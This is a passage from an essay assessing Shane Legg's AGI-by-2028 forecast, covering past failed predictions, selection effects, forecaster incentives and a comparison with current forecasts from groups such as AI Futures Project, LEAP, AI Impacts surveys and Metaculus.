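But other people have named fixed years and been wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online list of missed forecasts, includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that exponential growth in computing would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Moravec's case is uncomfortably close to Legg's because he also compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of what the brain needs. Computers became powerful enough roughly when he expected, but they still lacked humanlike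 abilities. Sticking to a date shows that a forecaster is serious, but a serious forecaster can still be wrong, as Moravec was.

Armstrong and Sotala help show which parts of such a forecast deserve trust by separating "grind", meaning progress that comes from hard work and money, from insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they guessed from its age probably wouldn't be solved soon. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to prove it in November 2026, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2012 could have predicted the year. Legg's supercomputer chart forecast grind, but his replacement for the cortex needed insight, which he had no comparable method for dating.

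He did do one thing they recommend and most forecasters skip, which was to publish shorter-range predictions that could be tested along the way.

### Why people remember this forecast

With enough forecasters, somebody will look good whatever happens. Suppose 100 people published dates for AGI around 2010. Ten understood the field well enough that each had a 50% chance of coming within three years of the right date. The other 90 were guessing, and each had a 10% chance. When AGI arrives, we should expect five of the well-informed forecasters and nine of the guessers to be right. A journalist who interviews one of those 14 at random has only a 36% chance of choosing a well-informed forecaster.

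Shorter-range predictions help a lot in telling well-informed forecasters from guessers. If all 100 people had also made an earlier prediction, with the same odds of being right and independent luck, about 2.5 well-informed forecasters and 0.9 guessers would get both right. The journalist's chance of finding a well-informed forecaster among them would rise to 74%. Legg's shorter-range predictions had a mixed record, so his forecast earns only part of that increase.

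Legg hasn't yet earned credit for the main date either, because AGI hasn't arrived. His forecast is still open, but so are many others. The median forecast in the cleaned dataset implied that AI would more likely than not arrive by 2037, so at least half of the forecasters haven't been proved wrong, though most of them get no attention.

Legg gets more attention because he co-founded DeepMind, and this adds a less obvious selection effect. If AI had stalled in 2012, DeepMind would probably have run out of money, and hardly anyone would now read his old blog. We are therefore much more likely to hear about Legg's forecast if AI moved quickly, which also makes the forecast look good.

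This objection has limits, because forum members were already quoting and debating the forecast at the end of 2010, before deep learning took off. In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Gwern Branwen noted that he had logged Legg's supercomputer prediction on a website for tracking forecasts. People who followed AGI closely already thought Legg was worth checking, which makes luck a weaker explanation than it would be for a forecaster picked at random from the list.

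Some good forecasts get no credit because they were made anonymously. For example, one participant at AGI-09 warned that AI might pass a third-grade exam through "advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a third-grader. That arguably describes the early 2020s better than anything in Legg's posts.

### Forecasters with a stake

Legg and Hassabis both have strong incentives to say that AGI is coming soon. DeepMind needed investors and then a buyer, and both men have spent their careers on the project. Company heads have a poor reputation for predicting when their own technology will arrive. Elon Musk, for example, spent a decade announcing that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away.

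Even without money at stake, people who volunteer a forecast tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of similar groups. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, the rest roughly agreed, and AI Impacts estimated the typical difference at around a decade. People with exciting views are more eager to publish them, and Legg published his forecast on his own blog.

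Self-interest matters much less for the original forecast than for the later ones. In December 2009 Legg had no company to promote, and most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in print, so an early date was more likely to damage an academic career than to help one. He seems to have started DeepMind because he believed the forecast. He could still have been biased towards a future he found thrilling, but so could nearly everyone who forecasts AGI.

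The founders' later statements deserve less credit than the 2010 forecast. But the founders know things that outsiders don't, including what their unreleased systems can do, so it is reasonable to consider their views alongside those of people outside the company.

Legg and Hassabis's influence on the outcome is a separate problem. Tyler reproduces a 1997 survey that asked Go programmers and players when a program would become world champion. Of the 29 people listed, four gave a date of 2010 or earlier, and more than half gave 2097 or later or no date at all. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. The people in the survey couldn't have known that a well-funded company would decide to make Go a priority, but Legg and Hassabis could make that decision themselves.

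Something similar may be true of AGI. DeepMind's success helped draw money and rivals into the field, and OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to build AGI first. How much difference this made depends on how far money can speed up AGI. The AGI-09 participants thought money would help little. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year in extra funding (or $1 billion, on some forms with a typo), they moved their dates by only a few years, and several thought the money would slow progress by attracting the wrong people. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, since the participants themselves would have benefited from the funding.

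They were probably wrong. Today's models need enormously expensive computing power, and researchers could not have trained them on 2009 budgets. Hassabis guesses that AGI would have arrived around 2040 without the commercial race. If he is right and it arrives in 2030, the race, which DeepMind helped to start, will have brought it forward by about a decade.

None of this would make a correct date less correct, since forecasters are supposed to take everything into account, including their own plans. But it does change what we could infer about Legg from a success. A builder who finishes a house on the day he named has shown that he is a good builder, which isn't quite the same as being good at predicting when other people will finish theirs. We should therefore trust Legg less on questions he can't influence, such as how society will respond to AGI.

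### What other forecasters say now

Forecasts from people outside DeepMind range from 2027 to 2050, but they are forecasts of different things.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Latest date | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | For one member, even odds before 2029 (August 2026) |
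| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 | No earlier date for this question |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | 50% by 2060 (2022) |
| Metaculus users, about 2024 | A system that passes several tests, including a long Turing test | 2033 | Around mid-century (2020) |
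| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | 50% by 2028 (2011 to 2025) |

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Its forecasts have moved a lot in 2026. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading laboratory would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

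In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their August forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain their favourite way of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. It starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2x, a gain of 1x over working without AI. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20x, a gain of 19x. Growing from 1x to 19x takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

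Three months later the group revised its forecasts again because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Halstead had given only a 60% chance that an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, would arrive by January 2030.

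A forecast that changes this fast reflects evidence, but it may change back just as fast. It also isn't fully independent of the AI companies, because Kokotajlo based his estimate of the speed-up partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, although he discounted their answers heavily. An AI could also conceivably replace every AI researcher and still miscount a bunch of keys, so reaching that milestone wouldn't guarantee Legg's minimal AGI.

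The LEAP panel's forecast is at the other extreme, perhaps partly because of how the question was worded. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the question was when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. Judging by the current argument over whether AGI is already here, that agreement could easily take years. Since the panel's first survey, the share of experts who think AI will most likely turn out to be the "technology of the century" has risen from 38% to 53%.

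AI researchers as a group now forecast much earlier dates than they used to. A table of past surveys from AI Impacts gives their median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people as 2059 in the 2019 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. These figures need careful handling, because the researchers surveyed in 2023 also put even odds on all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. It is hard to see why such machines would need another 69 years before they could do every job. The 2023 survey is also three years old, as old as GPT-4, and only 15% of those invited took part.

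Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, a LessWrong essay from about 2024, gives the site's date as 2033, so that figure predates most of the progress that has since changed other forecasters' dates. The Metaculus forecast had already moved from mid-century to 2033 by then.

Researchers and Metaculus users have moved towards Legg's date since 2020, while he has kept the same forecast. Their shift is better evidence in his favour than anything the founders have said about being on track, because most of these people had no stake in his forecast and started out disagreeing with it. The shift doesn't confirm that AGI will arrive around 2028, since they were reacting to the same few years of progress and could all be overreacting.

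Legg's forecast can miss by a wide margin and still be more accurate than most. If AGI arrives before 2034, his 2009 mean of 2028 will have been closer than the 2040 given by the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed. If it arrives before mid-2043, his forecast will also have been closer than the one AI researchers gave in 2019 with ten more years of evidence, although they were forecasting a more demanding kind of AI.
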